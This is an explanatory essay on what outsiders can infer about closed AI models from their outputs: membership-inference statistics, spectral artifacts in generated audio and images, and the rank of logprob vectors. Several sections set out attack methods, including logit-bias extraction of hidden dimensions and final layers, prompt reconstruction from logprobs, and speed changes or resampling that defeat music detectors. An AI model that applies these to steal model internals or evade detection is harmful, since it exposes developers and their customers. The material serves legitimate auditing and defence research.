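# What a Model's Outputs Reveal About Its Training and Capabilities: Statistical Evidence for Outside Audits

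## What can an outsider observe about a closed model, and when is it evidence?

Statistical auditing of closed AI models is the study of what a model's outputs reveal about how its developer built it. A closed model is one that people can use only through a chat product or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer does not release the training data or the weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama. A few fully open models, such as OLMo and Pythia, also come with their training data and code. In the university lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) lists money, legal liability, security and safety as developers' reasons for keeping models closed.

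Authors, customers, rivals and regulators want to know what is inside closed models, but they have only black-box access. They can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but they cannot see its weights or training data. The outputs can still carry information about training, because training shapes the weights that produce them, and some regularities of the training show up in the outputs. Whether a regularity counts as evidence depends on how much of the computation the API exposes and how often the same regularity would appear in a model whose developer had not done what the auditor suspects.

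### From a query to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Software first cuts the query into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network, usually of the type called a transformer, processes the sequence and produces a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, d. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, set out the remaining steps. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has d columns and one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

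ℓ = Wh

The result ℓ contains one raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta assume that a model resembling OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. For each token of its answer, such a model would compute 100,000 probabilities from 4,096 numbers.

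A sampler then draws one token at random according to the probabilities. Developers and customers can adjust the draw. Temperature is a constant that divides the logits before the softmax, and a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again.

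The customer always sees the text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the softmax produced. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and the more negative the number, the less probable the token. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which a Google Gemini model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The logprobs are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A customer who receives only text sees "Neutral" but not how probable the other labels were.

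An auditor can recover some of this by asking the same question many times. Ten thousand answers would include "Positive" about 80 times, give or take 9, which is enough for a usable estimate of its probability. But a token with a probability of one in ten million would almost certainly not appear in that many answers. The method is cruder still for models that reason before they answer, because each answer follows a different chain of hidden reasoning and the frequencies average over all of them.

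Identical queries can also produce different probabilities for reasons other than sampling. Finlayson and colleagues observed this in OpenAI's API and suggested that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. Getting different probabilities on different days is therefore not enough to show that the developer changed the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a black-box tester cannot separate the model from the filters that screen its inputs and outputs.

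### Levels of access

Text alone is the lowest level of access, and it is all an outsider gets with some of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs, along with the temperature and top-p settings, unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets software written for OpenAI's API query Claude models. The service ignores requests for logprobs, as well as the seed, a number that would otherwise help a tester reproduce a random draw. It gives no error message for most unsupported settings, so a careless auditor could wrongly believe that a setting was in effect.

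The next level of access would be a ranking of the candidate tokens, which would show that "Positive" ranked above "Negative" but not by how much. Logprobs also show the size of the gap. Dong describes an option in Google's Vertex AI service that returns the logprobs of the chosen token and of 1 to 20 leading alternatives, far fewer than the full vocabulary. Developers have reasons to withhold even these. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found in *What do your logits know?* that the top logits can carry information about an image that the task didn't call for.

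Access to logprobs can disappear and return. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. A test that relies on logprobs may therefore stop working between audits even if the developer never decided to obstruct it.

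With the weights, an auditor can compute every logit for any input, inspect the network's internal activity and train the model further. These levels of access are nested, since anyone with the weights can calculate logprobs and anyone with logprobs can generate text. Training records are a separate kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" and which includes data, code, documentation and the findings of internal tests. Such records can establish what a developer collected, but they do not by themselves let an auditor query the model. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training procedure can yield models that behave differently, so only access to the trained model gives evidence about the particular system that the developer released.

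Terms for these levels vary. Casper and colleagues class token probabilities as "grey-box" information because they expose a little of the model's inner workings. But a customer who receives logprobs through an ordinary API has only sent inputs and read outputs, which is still black-box access in the plain sense.

### The claims an auditor might test

Five kinds of claim come up again and again, and each has an innocent explanation that the auditor has to rule out.

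| Claim under test | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The developer trained the model on a particular text or dataset | The model never saw the text, which is simply easy to predict |
| The model is larger or smaller than its developer states | The stated size is right, and the outsider's estimate is off |
| The model owes its benchmark scores to having seen the questions | The model can solve such questions unaided |
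| The API serves a different model from the one it advertises | The advertised model is running, and its answers vary by chance |
| The developer trained the model on a rival's answers | Both developers used similar data and methods |

Researchers call a test of the first claim "membership inference". The last claim concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. The innocent explanation is especially hard to dismiss here because, as Finlayson puts it, "Similarity is not provenance". Two models with similar data and architectures can behave alike when neither developer copied anything.

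Size differs from the rest because the outsider is usually estimating a quantity rather than accusing anyone, so the range of error matters more than the rate of false accusation. A question about which model is being served can quickly become an accusation. In September 2024 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. Three days later another X user alleged that the Reflection API was passing queries to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleting the word "claude" from the replies. If so, asking the model its name would have been useless, and an investigator would have needed some trait of the answers that a word filter could not remove.

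### How a test can go wrong

To test an accusation, a statistician first assumes that it is false. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The auditor computes a number from the outputs, such as the probability the model assigns to a passage, and chooses a threshold beyond which to make the accusation. The false positive rate is how often the auditor makes the accusation when the null hypothesis is true, and the true positive rate is how often the auditor makes it when the accusation is correct. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

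*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses a thought experiment to define the null hypothesis precisely for claims about training data. A developer has collected a dataset that includes the disputed text, and flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove that text before training. The null hypothesis is that the text was removed. The false positive rate is then the probability, over all the randomness of training, that the test wrongly indicates that the model was trained on the text. This rate is hard for an outsider to measure, because they have only one finished model and cannot rerun the training.

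A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so it depends on which null hypothesis the auditor chose. In an example from Finlayson's lecture, a model is asked repeatedly for a random letter of the alphabet and returns only a, c, f, k and z, which suggests that the API is probably using top-k sampling with k equal to 5. If there were 20 answers and every letter were equally likely, the chance of seeing so few different letters would be less than one in a billion. But a language model need not spread its probability evenly over the alphabet, and one without any top-k limit might still give the same five letters nearly every time. The tiny p-value is evidence that the letters are not equally likely, which the auditor had no reason to assume in the first place, but it does not show that the API uses top-k sampling.

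Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random true case above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones too lax for any auditor to use, it can make a bad test look good. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) examined a simple test of whether an image was in a classifier's training data. It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of training and other images, but identified no training images when the false positive rate was held to 0.1%. A test that identified one training image in a thousand with certainty and guessed at the rest would have an AUC barely above 0.5, yet would be far more useful to an accuser. The same problem appears in *ImpMIA* (2025), where two methods both have an AUC of about 0.81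 but one of them fails at low false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, which is clearly better than reporting the AUC when a test will be used to make accusations.

Even a known false positive rate does not give the chance that an accusation is right. That also depends on how many of the developers under test are guilty. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 developers, of whom 10%, or 100, are guilty, and the test catches 90% of the guilty. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also accuses 45 of the 900 innocent developers. Of 135 accusations, 90 are correct, or about 67%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the expected number of innocent developers accused falls to 0.9, and about 99% of accusations are correct. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy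 Threats of Membership Inference*, use the general formula, where p is the share of guilty cases, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

share of accusations that are correct = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The next table keeps the true positive rate at 90% and varies the other two quantities.

| Share of developers who are guilty | Correct accusations at a 5% false positive rate | Correct accusations at a 0.1% false positive rate |
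|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |

If an auditor runs twenty independent tests on innocent developers, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false accusation is 64%. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits have this problem even when each uses fresh data. They add that a test can reject innocence but cannot confirm it, so a developer whose model passes may be innocent, or the test may have been too weak.

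### Leads and proof

Being right 67% of the time is very good for an investigator who must choose whose records to request first. A false lead wastes a few hours and may lead to an awkward letter. The investigator can use several weak tests, drop those that turn up nothing, and rely on a hunch about the base rate.

The 67% figure is weaker evidence in a lawsuit than it appears, because it assumes that 10% of the developers tested are guilty and nobody knows the real share. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. An accusation would seem to meet that standard if the share were 10%, but would probably be false if it were 1%. Jebreel and colleagues, writing about privacy, reject an accused party's plausible denial only if at least 95% of positive findings are correct. With a 10% share of guilty cases and a 90% true positive rate, meeting that requirement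 takes a false positive rate of roughly 0.5% or less.

The accuser must also defend the test's false positive rate to people with good reason to doubt it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an auditor showing a judge or jury that a model appears to recognise sensitive data. The defendant then runs the same test on closely similar items that were never in the training set, and it flags many of those too. For guidance on whether to admit expert testimony, US courts are likely to consult the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, released on 31 December 2025, according to *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts*, a briefing by the law firm Dechert.

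Output statistics cannot answer some questions, however low the error rate. Cen and Alur note that intent matters to blame in much of American law, and a model's answers do not show what its developers intended. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accordingly defines an audit of a leading AI company as one that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so no amount of querying from outside would qualify.

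A regulator, unlike an ordinary accuser, can shift the burden of proof to the developer. Cen and Alur observe that a developer presumed compliant gains nothing by handing over evidence, because the null hypothesis stands if it stays silent. If the regulator presumes non-compliance instead, the developer has a reason to open its records. A statistical result too weak to establish a violation might still justify requiring the developer to prove compliance.

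## What do frequency patterns in generated images, audio and text reveal?

An auditor can test a generated picture or song without logprobs, or even an account, because the evidence is in the file. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the strengths of those waves make up the signal's spectrum. Engineers measure audio frequencies in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. In an image, frequency means how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel, so a clear sky is mostly low frequencies, while hair and woven fabric contain many high ones. Some generators leave spectral artifacts, regularities in the spectrum that come from the generating process rather than from the scene or the music.

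### How upsampling creates peaks

Many music generators first produce a compact sequence of tokens. A second network, the decoder, then expands that sequence into tens of thousands of samples for each second of audio. Decoders often do this with layers called transposed convolutions or deconvolutions. A layer with stride k multiplies the number of samples by k. This is equivalent to inserting k − 1 zeros after every sample, then replacing each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same short list of learned weights, the kernel, at every position.

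Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, worked out what the zeros do to the spectrum. Suppose the layer receives samples x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on at a rate of f per second. After the zeros go in, the rate is kf and sample number n sits at position kn. The spectrum at frequency ξ is then

V(ξ) = Σₙ xₙ exp(−2πi ξ · kn / kf) = Σₙ xₙ exp(−2πi ξn / f)

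The zeros add nothing to the sum and the factor k cancels, so the formula is the same as for the original signal. Adding f to ξ multiplies each term by exp(−2πi n), which equals 1, so the spectrum repeats every f hertz. This repetition has no effect on the original signal, because a signal with f samples per second can only represent frequencies up to f/2. The expansion raises this limit to kf/2, so copies of the spectrum fall below it.

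The copies are easiest to see where the original spectrum has a sharp peak. It usually has one at 0 Hz, which represents the signal's average value. Neural networks tend to make this peak larger, since their layers commonly add constants and set negative values to zero. Copies of the peak appear at f, 2f, 3f and so on, up to kf/2. Counting the one at 0 Hz, the number of peaks a layer of stride k produces is therefore k/2, rounded down, plus 1.

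Take a decoder that outputs 48 kHz audio and whose last layer has a stride of 4. That layer receives 12,000 samples per second, so the peaks are at 0, 12 and 24 kHz. This is easy to check by hand. If the layer receives the constant signal 1, 1, 1, the zeros turn it into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which is the same as

vₙ = ¼ + ½ cos(πn/2) + ¼ cos(πn)

The first term is constant. The second completes a cycle every four samples, or 12,000 times a second, and the third completes one every two samples, or 24,000 times a second.

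The kernel multiplies each frequency by a factor, so it can make a peak taller or shorter but cannot move it. In special cases it could remove the peaks entirely, as four equal weights would by turning 1, 0, 0, 0 back into a constant. Afchar and colleagues think a short kernel is unlikely to cancel all the peaks, and many survived in the decoders they examined.

When a decoder has several such layers, each one copies the peaks left by those before it. Encodec, an open-source network that compresses and reconstructs audio, has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together multiply the sampling rate by 320. In its 48 kHz version, the predicted peaks are 150 Hz apart, which gives 161 peaks from 0 to 24 kHz.

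### What the positions of the peaks can show

A developer chooses the strides before training. Training then sets the kernel weights, which affect the heights of the peaks. Afchar and colleagues tested this by training the audio decoder DAC four times. Two runs used the same music collection with different random starting points, and the other two used different collections. The peaks were in the same places every time, with slightly different heights.

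Peak positions are therefore evidence about the decoder's design and reveal almost nothing about which songs the developer trained on. (Membership inference tests whether a generator was trained on a particular song or picture.) Peak positions also reveal the design only partly. A spacing of 150 Hz in 48 kHz audio implies that the strides multiply to 320, but strides of 5, 8, 4 and 2 would put peaks in the same places as Encodec's 8, 5, 4 and 2. An auditor would have to distinguish them by the peaks' relative heights, which are less reliable because training affects them.

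Similar frequency peaks in two generators' output do not by themselves show that one learned from the other, because developers reuse decoders. In *MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark of 361,166 tracks for testing music detectors, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) note that the generators MusicGen and MAGNeT both use Encodec. That alone would lead us to expect similar peaks. Liu and colleagues also found that detectors trained on some generators often recognised others. They suggested shared training data as one possible reason, since MusicGen and MAGNeT were trained on the same licensed music catalogues. But the shared decoder could also explain this result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

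### From checkerboards to music detectors

Research on this artifact began with images, where upsampling happens in two directions and can leave a faint checkerboard. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah described the pattern in 2016 and attributed it to overlap between neighbouring kernels. Others used such traces to detect images from generative adversarial networks, an early type of image generator. Audio researchers noticed "pitched noise" from the same cause in 2018, and some developers began choosing kernel sizes to avoid it. The 2025 paper added a Fourier explanation of why the peaks appear where they do, and evidence that their positions do not depend on the training data.

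Afchar and colleagues then built a detector from the theory. It averages a track's spectrum over time, which blurs the melody but keeps fixed peaks, and then subtracts the smooth background. A simple linear classifier uses the result to label the track as human or generated. The detector correctly labelled 99.87% of human tracks and at least 99.68% of tracks that had passed through each of three open-source systems. It also identified every test track from Suno v3.5 and Udio 130, two versions of commercial generators whose tracks were in its training data.

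The classifier detected only 39.83% of tracks from Udio 32, which it was not trained on. The researchers suspect that Udio changed its architecture between the two versions, but they had no way to check. An auditor could ask the company. The near-perfect commercial results also call for some caution, because the human and generated tracks came from different collections and a classifier could have relied on other differences between them. The learned peaks were also less clear for Udio than for Suno.

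Anyone who can edit audio can move the peaks. Playing a track at 1.1 times its normal speed shifts a 12 kHz peak to 13.2 kHz, where a detector designed for fixed peak positions will miss it. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of AI tracks that a detector flags with the share of flagged tracks that are AI-generated. On tracks from Suno v5, the 2025 detector's F1 fell from 0.998 to 0.008 when the speed varied at random between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal. Training the detector on speed-changed tracks raised its F1 only to 0.675.

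Dugelay and colleagues' own detector puts frequency on a logarithmic scale. A speed change multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which shifts the whole pattern sideways on this scale without changing its shape. The detector slides one learned pattern along the scale and keeps the best match. With speed-changed tracks in its training set, it reached an F1 of 0.986 on Suno v5, and the position of the match gave the speed factor with an average error of 0.0004. But it needs separate training for each generator, and its F1 on Suno v5 fell to 0.279 when the test tracks were pitch-shifted instead. The researchers did not test compression.

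Liu and colleagues tested the 2025 detector and two larger neural detectors on altered tracks. On unaltered tracks, the 2025 detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on AI and human music) was 97.6%. The table gives the percentage of altered AI tracks that each detector mistook for human music.

| Change to the AI track | Peak-based detector | ResNet18+Spec | AST |
|---|---|---|---|
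| Loudness normalisation | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| AAC compression | 7.7% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| OGG compression | 9.5% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| MP3 compression | 12.3% | 0.9% | 24.9% |
| Added noise | 19.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Pitch or tempo change | 93.6% | 11.3% | 4.2% |

Compression weakens the peaks but leaves them in place, so the peak-based detector still catches most tracks. AST does much better than that detector after a pitch or tempo change. It presumably relies on something other than fixed peak positions, which also makes its results harder to explain to a court.

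Resampling can remove the evidence. Dugelay and colleagues cite earlier work in which converting tracks to 22.05 kHz changed several detectors' verdicts on a large fraction of AI music. A file at that rate holds no frequencies above about 11 kHz, so the conversion would remove the 12 kHz peak in the worked example. A developer could also avoid creating peaks by using linear interpolation, which fills the gaps between samples with intermediate values instead of zeros. A constant signal then stays constant, although this method tends to reproduce high frequencies less well.

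Liu and colleagues also measured false positives by running the detectors on 8,672 human tracks uploaded before 2010, long before modern music generators existed. The peak-based detector did best but still flagged 5.6% of them, compared with about 0.1% or less in the 2025 paper's own tests. Its rate may be lower than the other detectors' partly because it rarely labels tracks as generated, since it also missed many tracks from several generators that Liu and colleagues had left out of its training. *Beyond Artifacts* (Han, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also describes weak performance on unfamiliar generators as a general problem for detectors that depend on artifacts, and proposes using vocals, audio effects and song structure instead.

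### Detail that image decoders lose

Image decoders add upsampling peaks, but they also lose detail, because many generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent representation, and the decoder must rebuild the pixels from it. Fine texture and sharp edges, which are the high-frequency part of the picture, usually degrade first.

*VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by compressing and rebuilding 100 highly detailed images. It compared continuous compressors, which store each patch of the picture as a list of ordinary numbers, with discrete ones, which store it as codes from a finite set and so suit models that predict tokens. It measured fidelity by peak signal-to-noise ratio, on which each increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold reduction in squared error. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the continuous compressors of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion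 3.5 Large scored 41.5 and 37.4 dB, and the best discrete one scored 31.1 dB. The systems also differ in other ways, including how far they compress, so the gap is not due only to discrete codes.

Missing detail is weaker evidence than an unexpected peak. Lin and colleagues had the originals to compare with, but a newly generated picture has no original. An auditor can only check whether it contains less high-frequency energy than photographs usually do, and blur, resizing and JPEG compression can reduce that energy in a real photograph. A developer can also hide the loss by sharpening the output.

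### Inferring the design of GPT-4o's image generator

*GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried to work out the undisclosed design of the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o from its pictures alone. It considered two possible designs. Both start with an autoregressive transformer, which produces a sequence of pieces, each depending on those before it. In one design, known as VAR, the pieces are successively finer versions of the whole picture. In the other, the transformer's output guides a diffusion head, a component that makes the picture by gradually removing noise.

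Researchers generated 10,000 images with a VAR-type system and 10,000 with a diffusion head, using the same prompts, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They then ran the classifier on images from GPT-4o, collected through the ordinary web interface because GPT-4o had no image generation API at the time. The classifier consistently labelled these images as diffusion, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4o probably has a diffusion head.

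The experiment shows that, on whatever features the classifier learned, GPT-4o's images resemble one set of training images more than the other. But a classifier with two labels must give one of them to every image, including images from a design that nobody considered. Suppose some third design leaves a trace that also appears in 0.1% of the diffusion images and 0.001% of the VAR images. A classifier that used this trace and started with equal probabilities for both labels would give diffusion a 99% probability, even though the trace is very rare in both sets. Repeating the test on thousands of GPT-4o images would not correct the mistake, since every image could carry the same trace.

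It is also unclear which part of the system the classifier recognised. Yan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o enlarges and sharpens its pictures in a separate step, because it returned a sharpened version of a blurry image it was told to leave unchanged. That step could leave upsampling artifacts regardless of what produced the picture. They also cite 99% accuracy on GPT-4o's images for NPR, a detector of upsampling artifacts, but their results table gives 78.25%, lower than several detectors not designed for that purpose. A stronger experiment would use many generators of each type, put all their images through the same sharpening step, and check whether the classifier can answer "neither" when shown a type it has never seen.

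*VTBench* examines GPT-4o's failures to copy images exactly. When Lin and colleagues asked it to recreate film posters, its copies scored only 17.8 dB, yet a text-reading model found errors in just 1.8% of the characters. Some discrete compressors with similar scores, working on smaller images, lost the text altogether. GPT-4o seems to have redrawn the posters from an understanding of what was on them. Lin and colleagues also asked it for an exact copy of an image of badly degraded text, and contrasted its response with that of diffusion-based editors, which tend to replicate their input.

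These failures would be consistent with an autoregressive model that takes in an image and then regenerates it. But both designs that Yan and colleagues considered begin with an autoregressive transformer, so the failures are not evidence against a diffusion head. *VTBench* describes GPT-4o's architecture as undisclosed and mentions an autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder as one possibility.

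The two studies conflict on a smaller point. Yan and colleagues reasoned that GPT-4o probably uses a continuous representation, partly because it copies images imperfectly and discrete compressors are known for faithful copying. But in *VTBench* the continuous compressors were generally more faithful, so poor copying is little reason to prefer that explanation. A sample image published by OpenAI may be a better clue to the overall design, and it required no statistics. It contains a diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels, though this is weaker evidence than technical documentation would be.

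### Attributing a picture to a known generator

Spectra are more useful when an auditor already has a list of candidate generators. *PRISM* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that computes the spectrum of each colour channel and divides it into 64 rings, from low frequencies to high. For each ring, it records the average strength of the waves and a summary of their phase, or where in their cycles they begin. A linear classifier then uses the resulting 384 numbers per image to choose a generator. Averaging within rings blurs individual peaks, so the method depends more on how energy is spread across frequencies.

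The researchers made 36,000 images with six generators and 40 prompts, and tested the classifier on prompts it had not been trained on. Over 1,000 random splits of the prompts, it identified the right generator 92.04% of the time on average, compared with about 17% for guessing. DALL-E 2, the only closed model of the six, was the hardest to identify. In a representative split, confusion between DALL-E 2 and SANA, an open model, accounted for 172 of the 575 errors.

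Accuracy ranged from 76.31% to 88.47% on four image collections made by others. Ricco and colleagues attribute the lower results mainly to mixed image sizes and to JPEG and WebP compression. They first trained the classifier on part of each collection, so these figures are for familiar generators with less uniform images. They did not test a generator missing from the training set. The classifier would label an image from such a generator with the name of a listed one, as would the two-way classifier for GPT-4o. An investigator could use PRISM to decide which of six companies to approach first, but only with some other reason to believe the list is complete.

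### Spectra of text

A language model has no upsampling layer to leave peaks in its text. To apply Fourier analysis, a researcher must first turn the text into numbers. The usual way is to run it through a language model whose probabilities are available, such as an open-weight one, and record the logprob of each token given the words before it. The result is a sequence ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on that drops wherever a word is surprising. For a text of N tokens, its Fourier transform is

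Lₘ = Σₙ ℓₙ exp(−2πi mn / N)

Frequency here means how often surprise rises and falls along the text. A pattern that repeats every ten tokens has a frequency of 0.1 cycles per token.

FourierGPT, a method from 2024, rescales each sequence of logprobs to remove the overall level of probability, then compares the spectra of human and machine text. SpecDetect, from 2025, uses a simpler measure, the total energy of the spectrum, which tends to be higher for human writing because people mix predictable and surprising words more freely. By Parseval's theorem, this total is proportional to the sum of the squared values in the original sequence. If the researcher subtracts the average first, total energy therefore measures how much the logprobs vary but not their rhythm.

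Both methods address whether a machine wrote a text, which is a separate question from how a developer trained that machine. The probabilities come from the scoring model, not the suspected model. Many language models tend to choose probable words, and a customer can strengthen or weaken that tendency by changing the temperature. A low-energy spectrum could therefore come from many different models and training sets, or from a person writing in a very formulaic style.

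Researchers can also fingerprint a model by the spectrum of its weight matrices, but only if they have the weights.

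## What do token probabilities reveal about a model's design and identity?

Token probabilities taken directly from the suspected model are better evidence than the spectrum of a text, because the last step of the computation forces them to satisfy a set of equations that differs between models. An auditor who collects enough probabilities can work out the model's hidden dimension, and one who already knows the equations can check whether a single output came from that model.

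### How outputs reveal the hidden dimension

The method relies on the formula for the logits, ℓ = Wh. Suppose a toy model has five tokens, A to E, and d = 2. Its matrix W turns the hidden vector h = (h₁, h₂) into these logits:

A = h₁, B = h₂, C = h₁ + h₂, D = h₁ − h₂, E = 2h₁ + h₂

Three prompts might give the following results.

| Prompt | h | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 | 10 |
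| 2 | (4, −3) | 4 | −3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the last five columns. The third row of logits is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows. The rank of a table is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a mixture of the rest. Here the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider tries, and this equals the hidden dimension.

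The same argument works at any size. Wh is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so all possible logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An outsider who collects more than d vectors will find that the rank stops growing at d. They need the logits of only somewhat more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

APIs return logprobs rather than logits, but subtracting the average from each set of logprobs gives values with the same limit on rank. This works because the softmax turns one answer's logits into logprobs by subtracting the same number from all of them, and subtracting the average removes that number.

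Rounding errors make every row look slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore compute singular values, which measure how much the collected vectors vary in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models, and their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by at most 1 on five of them. On GPT-2 Small they found 757 dimensions instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757, so the rank gives a lower limit on the hidden dimension.

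### What researchers recovered in 2024

Two groups discovered independently that this worked on commercial models. Both relied on logit bias, an API setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit and that customers use to encourage or block particular words. OpenAI's API returned only the five highest logprobs, but a researcher could add a large bias b to any four tokens and so lift them into the top five. The difference between a lifted token and the token that was already on top then gave the original gap:

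ℓᵢ − ℓ_top = logprobᵢ − logprob_top − b

The researcher could repeat this for other tokens to build up the full logit vector. Carlini and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The table lists their costs.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
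| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions, which is unusually strong validation for a black-box method. The company asked the researchers not to publish the two dimensions for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the embedding size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the apparent rank. The guess is reasonable but not certain, because babbage-002 has an embedding size of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

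A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor could inflate the estimated dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise too weak to materially affect the model's predictions. Adding noise to the logits may hide less. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the estimate for a toy model with 64 dimensions was still correct when the noise was about as large as the logits, although the recovered matrix became steadily less accurate as noise increased.

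### How providers restricted their APIs

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have since removed logit bias and return only the logprob of the generated token. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports more variation among providers.

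| Model | Most logprobs returned per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | none |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | none |
| All Claude models | none |

Access is also patchy among smaller providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable services on the marketplace OpenRouter returned logprobs.

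Providers also have reason to hide logprobs because these can expose a customer's or developer's hidden instructions. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the limit on rank to compress each set of probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 logprobs would carry the same information as all 100,277. The researchers trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from several consecutive compressed sets. It recovered word for word 60% of a collection of coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

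The restrictions have made estimating the hidden dimension much more expensive and less accurate, but not impossible. Ellis and colleagues assumed an API that returns one logprob per answer. They sent each of several unusual prompts up to a million times at a high temperature, until the answers to different prompts shared many tokens, and then analysed the logprobs of those tokens. Across 32 open models, the average error was 23%, with exact estimates for four models and estimates within 10% for twelve.

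Getting within 30% took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method, typically an estimated 400 billion per model. That many tokens would cost $400,000 at $1 per million, and a provider would probably notice the traffic. The largest errors, of 49–64%, may have occurred because even this many queries were too few. The method is unproven on the largest commercial models, since none of the test models had a hidden dimension above 4,096.

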